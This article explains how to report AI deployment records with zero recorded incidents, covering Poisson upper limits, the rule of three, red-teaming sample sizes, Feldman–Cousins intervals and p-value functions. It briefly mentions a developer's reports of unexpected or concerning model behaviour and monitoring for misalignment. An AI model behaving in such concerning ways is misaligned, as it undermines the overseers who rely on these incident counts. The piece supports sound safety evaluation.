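# Reporting zero incidents from AI deployments: one confidence interval or the whole p-value function

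## What a count of zero says under the simplest model

In statistics, a zero-numerator problem means estimating how often an event happens when it has not happened yet. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) repeats older examples such as a surgeon's perfect record, a vaccine trial with no major side effects, and an airline that has never had a fatal accident. Companies that deploy AI systems face the problem when a system has run for months without a recorded failure. In March 2026, OpenAI reported no conversations at its highest severity level among tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months, according to the trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand. That zero covers only those five months. In September 2026, the company published six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour from the preceding six months,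 alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*.

A system with a true incident rate above zero can still have no incidents by luck, so its operator or a regulator wants to know how high the rate could be. Under the simplest model of how incidents arise, anyone can work out an answer by hand.

### Incidents, exposure and rates

Suppose an AI assistant has handled 10 million sessions with no incidents. An incident is an event that meets a definition of failure the operator fixed before counting began. An operator who writes the definition afterwards can leave out whatever went wrong. Exposure, written T, is the amount of use over which incidents could have occurred, which here is 10 million sessions. For driverless cars, miles would be a more natural unit.

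The rate, λ, is the expected number of incidents per unit of exposure. Multiplying it by the exposure, T, gives the mean count, μ = λT, the expected number of incidents over the whole exposure. If the assistant's true rate were 1 incident per 5 million sessions, the mean count over 10 million sessions would be 2. The actual count could still be 0, 1, 5 or any other whole number, because the mean is an average over many imagined repetitions of the same 10 million sessions.

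A published zero is hard to use without these details. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which includes an audit of test results from AI developers, points out that a reported 0% does not establish a count of exactly zero when the report gives neither a denominator nor a rounding convention. Four failures in 1,000 trials, for example, also round to 0%. The unit of exposure can mislead as well. In one audited report, on Google's Gemini, a challenge counted as a success if any attempt succeeded, and the number of attempts ranged from 5 to 30 depending on the challenge, so a count of these challenges can't be treated as a count of independent trials.

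A count of zero also depends on how hard anyone looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers who see a count of zero to ask first how thorough the detection methods were, and then how many patients took part and for how long. For now, we assume that the company catches every incident and records no false alarms.

### The chance of seeing nothing

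The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count n when the mean count is μ:

P(n) = μⁿ e^(−μ) / n!

Under the simplest model, incidents are independent, so one incident makes another neither more nor less likely. The rate is also constant (stationarity), so the ten-millionth session carries the same risk as the first.

The derivation for zero incidents uses both assumptions. Suppose each session has the same small probability p of an incident. Because the sessions are independent, their chances of passing cleanly multiply, so the chance that all N pass cleanly is (1 − p)^N. When p is small, this is very nearly e^(−pN). Exposure measured in hours or miles can be divided into ever smaller pieces, and in the limit the chance of zero incidents is exactly e^(−λT), which is the Poisson formula with n = 0.

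| True rate | Mean count over 10 million sessions | Chance of zero incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 37% |
| 2 in 10 million | 2 | 14% |
| 3 in 10 million | 3 | 5.0% |
| 5 in 10 million | 5 | 0.67% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 0.0045% |

An assistant with a true incident rate of 1 in 10 million would show zero incidents more than a third of the time. If the true rate were 1 in a million, the chance of that would be about 1 in 22,000.

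The limits that follow depend on both assumptions. Deployed AI systems may well break both, since a single fault can cause many incidents at once and developers keep updating their models.

### The upper limit and the rule of three

To get from the table to a limit, the analyst picks an error probability α, the largest chance of missing the true value that she will accept, and finds the rate at which zero incidents would be exactly that improbable. With α = 0.05, which corresponds to a confidence level of 95%, the steps are:

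e^(−λT) = 0.05

λT = −ln 0.05 = 2.996

λ ≈ 3.0/T

For 10 million sessions with no incidents, the upper limit on the incident rate is 3 in 10 million, or roughly one incident in every 3.3 million sessions. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no incidents would have been less than 5%.

The 95% confidence level is a convention. *Statistics* (Cowan and Lista, 2025), a review chapter for particle physicists, lists an upper limit on the mean count of 2.30 at 90% confidence and 3.00 at 95%. The same formula gives 4.61 at 99%. So the same evidence could give the assistant a limit of 2.3, 3.0 or 4.6 in 10 million, depending on the confidence level.

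When exposure comes in separate trials, each of which either fails or does not, the binomial distribution gives an exact limit. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, which concerns small early trials of new treatments, sets (1 − p)^N = α and solves for p:

p = 1 − α^(1/N)

With 20 patients and α = 0.05, the binomial upper limit is 13.9%, while the shortcut 3/N gives 15%. With 10 million sessions, the binomial and Poisson limits agree to six significant figures. But the binomial model counts sessions that went wrong, while the Poisson model counts incidents and allows for several in one session.

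Statisticians call the shortcut 3/N the rule of three and usually credit it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). However, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, dates the rule's first appearance in the medical literature to 1975, and Winkler and colleagues cite a 1981 note on it by Louis.

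Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series included a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limits on the risk of such an injury still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. Eypasch and colleagues thought it premature, even irresponsible, to call such an operation the method of choice on the basis of one study.

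The same arithmetic applies to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke an AI model into harmful output. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that zero harmful outputs in 520 prompts gives a 95% upper limit of 0.57% on the harm rate, and zero in 2,100 prompts, the largest test suite in its review, gives 0.14%. A model with a true harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce no harmful output on a suite of 313 prompts 73% of the time. Lowering the upper limit to 1 in 1,000 takes about 2,995 trials with no harmful output. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the same figure for software that reads financial documents.

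Ten million clean sessions give a limit several thousand times lower than the best of those suites, which is the main advantage of deployment records as evidence. The two limits concern different rates, though, since ordinary users are mostly not trying to cause harm. Cook points out in *First time seeing a rare event* that the interval shrinks in proportion to 1/N after zero events, but only as 1/√N with a moderate mix of successes and failures. Tripling the clean record cuts the limit to a third, so the company would need 30 million clean sessions to claim a limit of 1 in 10 million.

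### Likelihood, p-value, interval and coverage

The derivation of the limit used several ideas that are easy to confuse when the count is zero, partly because two of them give the same number in that case.

The likelihood function is the probability of the observed data, viewed as a function of the unknown rate. The assistant had zero incidents in T = 10 million sessions, so the likelihood of a rate λ is e^(−λT), and the last column of the table lists this value for six rates. We can use the likelihood to compare rates. For example, zero incidents are 7.4 times as probable at a rate of 1 in 10 million as at a rate of 3 in 10 million. The likelihood is not a probability distribution for the rate, as Cowan and Lista note. The 37% in the table is the chance of zero incidents if the rate is 1 in 10 million, but people often misread such a figure as the chance that the rate is 1 in 10 million.

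The p-value for a proposed rate is the probability, if that rate were the true one, of seeing the observed count or a lower one. No count is lower than zero, so the assistant's p-value is the same as its likelihood, e^(−μ). After one incident they would differ, because the likelihood would be μe^(−μ), while the p-value would also include the chance of zero incidents and equal (1 + μ)e^(−μ). For a proposed rate of 1 in a million, the assistant's p-value is 0.000045, and an analyst would reject that rate. For 1 in 10 million it is 0.37, which gives no reason to reject the rate.

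A confidence interval contains every rate whose p-value in this test is greater than α, so it ends where the p-value equals α. At 95% confidence, the assistant's interval runs from 0 to 3 in 10 million. Since it starts at zero, its top end is an upper limit.

Coverage is how often, over repeated samples, a method's intervals contain the true value. Suppose many companies each run an identical assistant for 10 million sessions and calculate a 95% upper limit from their own count. Cowan and Lista give upper limits on the mean count of 3.00 after zero incidents, 4.74 after one and 6.30 after two. If the true mean count is 2, every company's interval contains it. If it is 4, the intervals of companies with zero incidents miss it (e^(−4), or 1.8% of the total). If it is 5, the intervals of companies with zero or one incident miss it (4.0%). The share of intervals that miss never exceeds 5%. It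 is often lower because counts are whole numbers, so the method cannot have exactly 95% coverage at every true rate.

The 95% therefore describes the procedure, not the chance that this assistant's rate is below 3 in 10 million. Confidence intervals belong to frequentist statistics, which does not assign probabilities to the value of a rate. A Bayesian analyst does, but must choose a probability distribution for the rate before seeing the data.

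### Why an estimate of zero is not a rate of zero

The obvious estimate of the rate is the count divided by the exposure, which is zero. It is also the maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning that no other rate makes the clean record more probable. But the likelihood is almost as high at rates slightly above zero. At a rate of 1 in a billion sessions it is 0.99, compared with 1 at a rate of zero, so an analyst with 10 million sessions could not tell the two rates apart. For a service with a billion sessions a month, the difference is about one incident a month.

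Cook explains the distinction in terms of absolute and relative error. An estimate of zero can be very accurate in absolute terms, because the true rate is probably tiny. But we can have no confidence in its relative accuracy, because if the true rate is above zero, the estimate is too low by an infinite factor. One incident in the next session would raise the assistant's estimated rate from zero to about 1 in 10 million. The 95% upper limit would rise proportionally much less, from 3.0 to 4.7 in 10 million.

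A count of zero can mislead people who use it to make a decision. Winkler and colleagues take an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand in which an established contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan, causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent causes none in 167 patients. This doesn't show that the new agent is safer, because the upper limit for its risk is 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk. If the two agents were equally dangerous, a group of 167 patients would have no serious reactions about 78% of the time.

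In their other, starker case, an experimental programme screened newborns for rare metabolic disorders and had about 13,000 correct negative results before its first positive, which came from the daughter of one of the three. With a false-positive rate of zero, Bayes' rule makes it certain that she had the disorder. About 13,000 correct negatives cannot support that certainty for a disorder that affected about 1 newborn in 250,000.

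Reporting the upper limit instead avoids this mistake, but readers may then take the limit for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how regulatory guidance has drug companies use the rule of three to assign a frequency to side effects that never appeared in trials, which makes some of them look more common than they are. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson consider a hospital that moves 100 low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds and sees no harm. The upper limit is 3%, but that is a worst case, and the hospital's managers would also like to know the likely risk. For this, Quigley, Revie and Dawson propose the estimate 2/(5n), chosen to keep the largest expected error small. For the assistant's 10 million sessions, it gives a rate of 1 in 25 million.

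The same clean record supports an estimate of 0 or 0.4 in 10 million, and an upper limit of 2.3, 3.0 or 4.6, depending on the method and the confidence level. An operator can publish a single interval at a stated level, such as the one that the physicists Feldman and Cousins devised for counts of rare events. Or it can publish a curve showing the p-value and the likelihood at every possible rate, as the statisticians Fraser, Reid and Wong proposed, and let readers choose the level.

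## One interval: the Feldman–Cousins method

The main argument for reporting a single interval is its guaranteed coverage. The method that produces a 90% interval misses the true incident rate at most 10% of the time, whatever that rate is. So even if every system has a different rate, a regulator who receives 90% intervals from 200 operators should expect at most about 20 to be wrong, though she can't tell which.

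The guarantee is most useful when the people calculating the interval want it to be low, as a company reporting on its own AI system would. A rule fixed in advance leaves them nothing to choose after they see the count. But the standard rules of the 1990s let analysts decide which type of interval to report after seeing the result, and sometimes gave no interval at all. Feldman and Cousins (1998), in *A Unified Approach to the Classical Statistical Analysis of Small Signals*, proposed a single rule that fixes both problems. They were working on searches for neutrino oscillations, in which one type of neutrino turns into another. The signal in such a search is small, cannot be negative and may well be zero.

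### Empty intervals

The standard method can give an empty interval when some recorded events are not real incidents. Suppose a monitoring tool flags possible incidents, and the company knows from tests that it raises 3 false alarms on average over 10 million sessions. This average is the background, b. If μ is the mean number of real incidents, the total count follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ + b:

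P(n|μ) = (μ + b)ⁿ e^(−(μ + b)) / n!

Suppose the tool flags nothing. The one-sided 90% limit solves e^(−(μ + 3)) = 0.10, which gives μ + 3 = 2.30 and so μ = −0.70. A mean count cannot be negative, so the interval contains no possible value. Even a system with no real incidents would have only a 5% chance of producing no flags, which is below the 10% threshold, so the method rejects μ = 0 along with every other possible value.

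The same thing happens with measurements. Cousins (2018), in *Lectures on Statistics in Theory*, recalls experiments that measured the square of the neutrino's mass. The square cannot be negative, but random error pushed several results below zero. If the error has a standard deviation of 1, the standard 90% upper limit is the result plus 1.28, so a result of −1.8 gives a limit of −0.52 and an empty interval. When the true value is zero, the interval is empty 10% of the time.

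An empty interval is consistent with the guarantee because it counts as one of the 10% that miss. Feldman and Cousins thought the guarantee was of little use to an analyst who knows that her interval is one of the misses. They traced the problem to a hidden second test, since an empty interval in effect rejects the whole model, including the background estimate, at the error probability she chose for the interval. They wanted to separate the two decisions, so that she always gets an interval and can then ask whether the count was suspiciously low for any allowed mean.

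With no background, a count of zero can't produce an empty interval, because zero incidents are certain when μ = 0. So only the other fault matters for the assistant with 10 million clean sessions and no false alarms.

### Flip-flopping

Feldman and Cousins illustrate this fault with an imaginary Physicist X, who measures a quantity that cannot be negative, again with a standard deviation of 1. If the result is below 3, X reports a 90% upper limit. If it is above 3, X reports a central 90% interval, which has a 5% chance of missing the true value on each side. Either type has 90% coverage if X always uses it, but that coverage is lost when X chooses between them based on the result.

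Suppose the true value is 2. X's upper limit is too low whenever the result is more than 1.28 below 2, which happens 10% of the time. X's central interval lies entirely above 2 whenever the result is more than 1.64 above 2, which happens 5% of the time. Together they miss 15% of the time, so X's "90%" intervals have 85% coverage. Coverage is also 85% for every other true value between 1.36 and 4.28. Feldman and Cousins called this policy flip-flopping and thought that nobody had recognised the problem before.

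An operator who counts incidents can make the same mistake. The table gives three kinds of 90% interval for the mean count when there are no false alarms, using figures from Cowan and Lista. The last column gives the Feldman–Cousins intervals.

| Incidents | One-sided | Central | Feldman–Cousins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 2.30 | 0 to 3.00 | 0 to 2.44 |
| 1 | 0 to 3.89 | 0.05 to 4.74 | 0.11 to 4.36 |
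| 2 | 0 to 5.32 | 0.36 to 6.30 | 0.53 to 5.91 |
| 3 | 0 to 6.68 | 0.82 to 7.75 | 1.10 to 7.42 |
| 4 | 0 to 7.99 | 1.37 to 9.15 | 1.47 to 8.60 |
| 5 | 0 to 9.27 | 1.97 to 10.51 | 1.84 to 9.99 |
| 6 | 0 to 10.53 | 2.61 to 11.84 | 2.21 to 11.47 |

An operator might report the one-sided limit after zero incidents, to show how low its rate must be, and the central interval after one or more, to estimate the rate. If the true mean count is 2.31, the operator sees zero incidents 9.9% of the time and reports a limit of 2.30, which is too low. It sees six or more incidents 3.1% of the time and reports an interval that starts at 2.61 or higher. Only counts from 1 to 5 give an interval that contains 2.31, and their total probability is 87.0%.

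Coverage is between 87% and 88% for true means from 2.31 to 2.61, and at least 90% elsewhere. If the operator had always used one-sided limits, coverage at a true mean of 2.31 would have been 90.1%. With central intervals throughout, it would have been 96.9%.

A shortfall of three percentage points over a narrow range of rates is not a large error, but readers cannot detect it. After zero incidents, an operator publishes the same limit, 2.30, whether or not they would have switched to a central interval after a different count. Whether 2.30 is a valid 90% limit depends on whether they would have switched.

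Wittek, Bartko and colleagues (2007), in *Comments on the Unified approach to the construction of Classical confidence intervals*, think the problem has a simpler solution. They derive a general formula for the coverage in the Gaussian example, 1 − 1.5α, where α is the error probability, and argue that there was no good reason to expect a mixed policy to have coverage 1 − α. An experimenter who wants to mix central intervals and upper limits can pair a central 90% interval with a 95% upper limit. The upper end of a central 90% interval is already a 95% upper limit, so it stays the same when the experimenter switches between them.

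Their solution also works for incident counts and needs no new theory. But after zero incidents it gives an upper limit of 3.00, while the more complicated Feldman–Cousins method gives a tighter limit of 2.44.

### Neyman's construction

All three columns of the table come from a general procedure that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in the 1930s. For incident counts it has four steps.

1. Take one possible mean count μ and calculate the probability of every count n.
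2. Rank the counts by a rule fixed in advance. Accept them in that order until their total probability is at least 1 − α.
3. Repeat this for every other possible mean.
4. After observing a count, put into the interval every mean that accepted it.

To see why the interval has the stated coverage, suppose the true mean is 2 and α is 0.10. The counts accepted for a mean of 2 have a total probability of at least 90%. Whenever one of them is observed, step 4 includes 2 in the interval, so the interval contains 2 at least 90% of the time. The same argument works for any other true mean, so the analyst doesn't need to know which one is true.

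Because counts are whole numbers, the total in step 2 usually exceeds 90%. Feldman and Cousins consider this unfortunate rather than prudent. They think a 90% interval should miss the true value 10% of the time, and that an analyst who wants to miss it less often should choose a higher confidence level.

Cousins suspects that Neyman would have prevented a lot of confusion by calling the results "coverage intervals", after the one property the proof establishes.

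The ranking rule determines the type of interval. If the rule ranks the lowest counts last, a mean is excluded only when the count is too low, and the result is a one-sided upper limit. If the rule leaves out up to 5% of the probability at each end, the result is a central interval. The proof of coverage works for any ranking that the analyst chooses before seeing the data. Physicist X's policy fails because no single ranking produces its intervals. When the true value is 2, the results whose intervals include 2 have a total probability of only 85%.

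Cowan and Lista explain that Step 2 is also a significance test of each mean. Its p-value is the total probability of the observed count and every count that ranks no higher, so a different ranking gives a different p-value for the same data.

### The ordering ratio

Feldman and Cousins rank each count by a ratio of two probabilities:

R = P(n|μ) / P(n|μ_best)

Here μ_best is the allowed mean that makes the count n most probable. With a background b, μ_best is n − b, or zero when n is less than b. The ratio cannot exceed 1, and it equals 1 when μ = μ_best.

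Their worked example has a background of 3 and tests a mean of 0.5 real incidents at the 90% level.

| Rank | Count | R | Probability if μ = 0.5 | Probability under best mean | Best allowed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.97 | 18.9% | 19.5% | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.96 | 21.6% | 22.4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.83 | 18.5% | 22.4% | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.75 | 13.2% | 17.5% | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.71 | 10.6% | 14.9% | 0 |
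| 6 | 0 | 0.61 | 3.0% | 5.0% | 0 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.48 | 7.7% | 16.1% | 3 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.26 | 3.9% | 14.9% | 4 |

The six top-ranked counts have a total probability of 85.8%, which is not enough, so the next count, 6, is also included, bringing the total to 93.5%. The acceptance region for a mean of 0.5 is therefore 0 to 6. It would be 1 upwards under the one-sided ranking and 1 to 7 under the central ranking. After a count of zero, both standard methods therefore reject a mean of 0.5, but the Feldman–Cousins method does not.

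The row for zero shows why. A count of zero has a probability of only 3.0% if μ is 0.5, but even the best-fitting allowed mean gives it a probability of only 5.0%. Because zero is unlikely under every allowed mean, observing it is weak evidence against μ = 0.5.

This is also why the intervals are never empty. For any count, the best allowed mean gives a ratio of 1, the highest possible. The count is therefore in that mean's acceptance region, so the interval contains at least that mean.

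The same ranking removes the temptation to flip-flop. The operator uses one column of intervals for every count, and the lower end rises above zero automatically as incidents accumulate. With no background, this happens at the first incident, where the 90% interval is 0.11 to 4.36. Because counts are whole numbers, the set of means whose acceptance regions include the observed count sometimes has a gap. Feldman and Cousins fill the gap, which makes the interval slightly more conservative than necessary.

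For zero to five incidents, the Feldman–Cousins intervals are narrower than the central ones. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physicists* (2015) likewise shows central intervals as the widest of three types that all have the required coverage.

According to Cousins, he and Feldman searched the statistics literature on confidence intervals and found no precedent for their ranking. Shortly before publication, Feldman realised that the same ranking was in a standard textbook by Kendall and Stuart, in a chapter on hypothesis tests. This helped the method by showing physicists that it had a basis in established statistics. Giunti, in *A new ordering principle for the classical statistical analysis of Poisson processes*, reports that the Particle Data Group, which publishes the field's standard reference work, promptly adopted the method. It is still in use. *VERaiPHY* (2026), on the validation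 of AI methods in physics, credits it with avoiding "ad hoc switching between interval types".

### The limit after zero incidents

With no background, the upper limit after zero incidents follows from a short derivation. The best mean for a count n is now n itself. For a count of zero, the best mean is zero, which makes that count certain, so

R(0) = e^(−μ) / 1 = e^(−μ)

For a count of 1 or more, the factorials cancel:

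R(n) = μⁿe^(−μ) / (nⁿe^(−n)) = e^(−μ) × (eμ/n)ⁿ

A count therefore ranks no higher than zero when (eμ/n)ⁿ is at most 1, which means when n is at least eμ, or 2.718 times the mean being tested. The p-value adds up the probabilities of zero and of all those counts:

p = e^(−μ) + P(N ≥ eμ)

where N is a Poisson count with mean μ. The first term is the one-sided p-value from the simplest model. The second is new, and comes from counts much higher than the mean.

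For means below 1/e, or about 0.37, every count from 1 upwards ranks below a count of zero, so the p-value is 1. As the mean rises further, the p-value falls, and the upper limit is the mean at which it reaches α. The limit has no simple formula, because N takes only whole values, but it is easy to find numerically.

| Confidence level | One-sided limit | Feldman–Cousins limit | e^(−μ) at that limit | P(N ≥ eμ) at that limit |
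|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68.27% | 1.15 | 1.29 | 0.275 | 0.042 (4 or more) |
| 90% | 2.30 | 2.44 | 0.087 | 0.013 (7 or more) |
| 95% | 3.00 | 3.09 | 0.045 | 0.005 (9 or more) |
| 99% | 4.61 | 4.74 | 0.009 | 0.001 (13 or more) |

Feldman and Cousins ran the whole construction by computer on a fine grid of means. Their tables give the same four limits: 1.29, 2.44, 3.09 and 4.74. For the assistant with 10 million clean sessions, the upper limit on the incident rate is therefore 2.44 in 10 million at 90% confidence and 3.09 in 10 million at 95%.

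### Why 2.44 and not 2.30

Both limits come from the same record of zero incidents and the same confidence level, but the two methods divide their 10% of errors differently. A one-sided method puts all of them at low counts, so it rejects any mean under which zero incidents have a probability below 10%. The Feldman–Cousins method also has to reject some high counts, or its intervals could never have a lower end above zero. That leaves less than 10% for the low counts.

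A mean of 2.4 falls between the two limits. It gives zero incidents a probability of 9.1%, so the one-sided method rejects it. For the same mean, the ordering ratio ranks the counts 2, 3, 4, 1, 5 and 6 first, in that order, and their total probability is 89.8%. This is just short of 90%, so the Feldman–Cousins method must also accept the next count in the ranking, which is zero. Counts from 1 to 6 reach 90% without zero only when the mean rises to about 2.44.

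Feldman and Cousins call the looser limit a "necessary cost" of correcting the undercoverage that flip-flopping causes. In their Gaussian example, the 90% upper limit for a measured value of exactly zero rises considerably, from 1.28 to 1.64, which is the standard 95% limit. With incident counts the increase is much smaller. The 90% limit of 2.44 is only 6% above the one-sided limit, and at 95% confidence the difference is 3%.

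The choice of ranking can matter more than that. Ranking counts by their plain probability under μ also gives valid coverage, and Feldman and Cousins discuss a set of intervals that Crow and Gardner built similarly. For zero incidents, ranking by plain probability gives a 90% upper limit of 2.99.

An operator could avoid the higher limit by committing, before counting begins, to report a one-sided upper limit whatever the count. The 90% limit after zero incidents is then 2.30, and it is valid. A regulator who only wants to know how high the rate could be might prefer this. But after six incidents the operator would have to report that the mean is at most 10.53, without giving a lower limit, even though the system clearly fails fairly regularly. If the operator would abandon the commitment in that case, 2.30 is not a valid 90% limit even when no incidents occur. The Feldman–Cousins limit after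 zero incidents is 6% higher, but it doesn't depend on anyone keeping such a commitment.

### Objections to the method

A reader could easily mistake 2.44 for an ordinary 90% upper limit. Cowan and Lista point out that the confidence level applies to the whole interval and is not the probability that the upper end lies above the true value. Wittek and colleagues calculated that probability for a 90% interval, in an example with a background of 3 and a smoothed version of the Poisson distribution. It was between 94.4% and 100%, depending on the true mean. They suggest calling the upper end the "upper edge of the confidence interval". For incident counts with no background, the probability is about 91% at true means just above 2.44. A reader who mistakes 2.44 for an ordinary limit will therefore be too cautious.

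Other physicists object that correct coverage is not enough to make an interval sensible. *The Statistical Analysis of Gaussian and Poisson Signals Near Physical Boundaries* praises the method for not making experimenters choose in advance between a limit and an interval, but criticises the intervals it gives for extreme results. For example, a measurement three standard deviations below zero gives a 68.27% interval from 0 to 0.04. Across all experiments, the method's intervals contain the true value 68.27% of the time, but this one excludes most of the true values that could have led to the measurement.

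Giunti and Laveder (2000), in *The Power of Confidence Intervals*, turn this into a general argument. Many rankings have the same coverage, so they say an analyst should also compare how well the rankings reject false values. Near zero, they want a method that is good at rejecting values below the true one. They don't mind if it is poor at rejecting values above it, because an experiment can hardly distinguish such small values. Of the three new methods they compare, Feldman and Cousins's does worst by this standard, and Giunti and Laveder consider its upper limits too strict to be reliable.

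These criticisms are strongest when the estimate is below zero. Mandelkern (2002), in *Setting confidence intervals for bounded parameters*, also found that competing methods give substantially different intervals in that case. For a clean record with no false alarms, the estimate is exactly zero and the 90% limits from the table lie between 2.30 and 3.00. With false alarms, the criticisms become serious because the count can fall below the background.

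Even in the simplest case, one can object that the limit of 2.44 depends on the probability of seeing seven or more incidents, although the operator saw none. The likelihood, e^(−μ), does not depend on that probability. Cousins quotes the physicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys, who complained that using p-values can mean rejecting a true hypothesis because it failed to predict results "that have not occurred". A frequentist would answer that coverage describes what happens over many repetitions, so it has to take other possible counts into account. This is a fair answer, but it will satisfy only an operator or regulator who wants coverage.

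The guarantee also depends on fixing the confidence level in advance. Choosing it after seeing the count is much like flip-flopping. An operator with zero incidents who can choose any level between 68.27% and 99% can report any limit from 1.29 to 4.74 in 10 million, and would be tempted to pick a low one.

Physicists have nevertheless found a use for confidence levels they did not fix in advance. Cousins describes how the CDF collaboration, a particle physics experiment, measured a quantity called sin 2β and mainly wanted to know whether it was greater than zero. CDF reported that the Feldman–Cousins interval just reached zero at a level of 93%. Cousins and others discussed by email what this number meant, since it was clearly not the coverage of a planned interval. They eventually agreed that it was equivalent to a p-value of 0.07.

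By the same calculation, the assistant's interval just reaches a rate of 3 in 10 million at a confidence level of 94.6%, so the p-value for that rate is 0.054. An operator could calculate the p-value for every possible rate and publish them all. Fraser, Reid and Wong would prefer something close to this over a single interval.

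## The whole p-value function, shown with the likelihood

The proposal to publish a curve grew out of a dispute over which interval to publish. In 2002 Statistical Science printed Mandelkern's review of confidence intervals for quantities that cannot be negative, followed by comments from six statisticians and his reply. Most of the comments were about intervals, but Leon Gleser suggested reporting the likelihood function itself as the measure of evidence. Mandelkern partly agreed, replying that physicists might do better to publish the likelihood instead of a confidence interval, at least in ambiguous cases.

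Van Dyk (2002), another of the six, doubted in *Comment* that a better interval could solve the problem. An empty interval means that the observed count is improbable under every mean the model allows. Van Dyk takes this as evidence that the model is wrong, which a new method for constructing intervals under the same model cannot fix. Physicists had by then filled workshops at CERN and Fermilab to discuss unsatisfactory intervals, and van Dyk suspected that such results were too common to all be bad luck.

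Fraser, Reid and Wong (2004), in *Inference for bounded parameters*, took up Gleser's suggestion and added to it. They recommended publishing both the likelihood function and the p-value function as the full evidence about the unknown mean. The team that searched for the top quark at Fermilab had already reported one point on the second curve, the p-value for a signal of zero, and Fraser and colleagues wanted the p-value for every other possible signal as well. They quoted a member of that team, Pekka Sinervo, who said that delays of several years in some experimental programmes were at stake in the struggle between Bayesian and frequentist views.

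### What an interval leaves out

Fraser and colleagues object that a confidence interval turns evidence into a binary decision to accept the values inside it and reject those outside. They trace this practice to the theory of hypothesis tests that Neyman and Pearson developed in the 1930s.

For the assistant with 10 million clean sessions, the 90% Feldman–Cousins interval runs from 0 to 2.44 incidents per 10 million sessions. It includes a rate of 2.4 but excludes 2.5, although the chance of a clean record is similar at both rates (9.1% and 8.2%). It also includes a rate of 0.1, although a clean record is ten times as probable at that rate as at 2.4.

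Suppose a regulator will tolerate at most 1 incident in 5 million sessions, which is a mean count of 2. She learns from the interval only that the record does not rule out this rate. The p-value function shows her that a system exactly at her threshold would have no incidents 13.5% of the time. A second regulator with a looser threshold of 5 in 10 million can read 0.67% from the same curve. Neither regulator depends on the operator's choice of confidence level, and the operator has no chance to choose one after seeing the count.

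Each of these readings of the curve has a frequentist guarantee. If the regulator fixes a threshold beforehand and the true rate equals it, the p-value there will be 5% or lower at most 5% of the time. The guarantee no longer holds if she looks at the curve first and then picks a threshold that gives the answer she wants.

Someone still has to decide whether to allow the system. In *p-Values*, Fraser (2017) wants statisticians to record where the data lie and leave the judgement to the relevant research community. He applies this even to the "5 sigma" standard for discovering the Higgs boson, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million. For deployed AI, the argument would be that the company should not make the regulator's decision by choosing a confidence level.

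Fraser and colleagues' second complaint is that average coverage can hide how a method performs in a particular case. The repetitions behind a coverage figure can include recognisably different groups of results, which the statistician R. A. Fisher called "recognizable subsets". A method can have 95% coverage overall while giving an empty interval after some results and the whole range of possible values after others. Anyone who sees these intervals knows that the true confidence is zero for the empty one and 100% for the whole range. Fraser and colleagues think it is a mistake to sacrifice performance in the case at hand for a good average.

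### The two functions

Suppose an operator records n events, of which an average of b are false alarms, and μ is the mean number of real incidents. The likelihood function is

L(μ) = c (b + μ)ⁿ e^(−(b + μ))

where c is any positive constant, since only ratios between likelihoods matter.

The p-value is harder to define because counts are whole numbers. Fraser and colleagues compare it to a percentile on a standardised test. If many pupils have the same score, one can count a pupil's ties as below her or leave them out, and her percentile depends on the choice. For the same reason, a count has two p-values for each mean. Reid and Fraser, in *Likelihood Inference in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters*, call them the upper and lower p-values:

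upper p-value = P(N ≤ n)

lower p-value = P(N < n)

N is a Poisson count with mean b + μ. Fraser and colleagues report the whole range between the p-value that excludes the observed count and the p-value that includes it. If an analyst repeated the experiment many times under the true mean and picked a point uniformly at random from that range each time, the points would spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a continuous measurement, the p-value itself spreads evenly, and this property gives confidence intervals their coverage.

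A range is awkward to plot, so they also offer a compromise, the mid-p-value, which counts half of the ties:

mid-p-value = P(N < n) + ½P(N = n)

With zero incidents and no false alarms, the lower p-value is 0 for every mean μ, the upper p-value is e^(−μ), and the mid-p-value is e^(−μ)/2.

Halving the curve to get the mid-p-value lowers the upper limit by ln 2, or 0.69, at every confidence level. The 95% limit falls from 3.00 to 2.30, which makes a clean record look better, but coverage drops below 95%. A system whose true mean is just above 2.30 has zero incidents 10% of the time, and the limit is then too low. The compromise is reasonable for a plot, but an operator who reads a limit from the mid-p curve without saying so is reporting a 90% limit as a 95% limit.

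Fraser and colleagues also plot the likelihood because it is easy to combine across sets of data. Suppose the assistant has no incidents one month and one the next, with 10 million sessions each month. Multiplying the two monthly likelihoods gives the likelihood for one incident in 20 million sessions, apart from a constant factor. For a test of a rate of 2 in 10 million, multiplying the two monthly p-values gives 5.5%, but the correct p-value for the combined data is 9.2%.

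The likelihood uses only the count the operator saw, so it also avoids Jeffreys's complaint about results that never occurred. But it has no obvious scale on its own. Evans and Zheng (2026) point out in *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief* that nobody has a clear rule for how low a relative likelihood must be before it counts as evidence against a value. They also doubt that the same ratio means the same thing in every setting.

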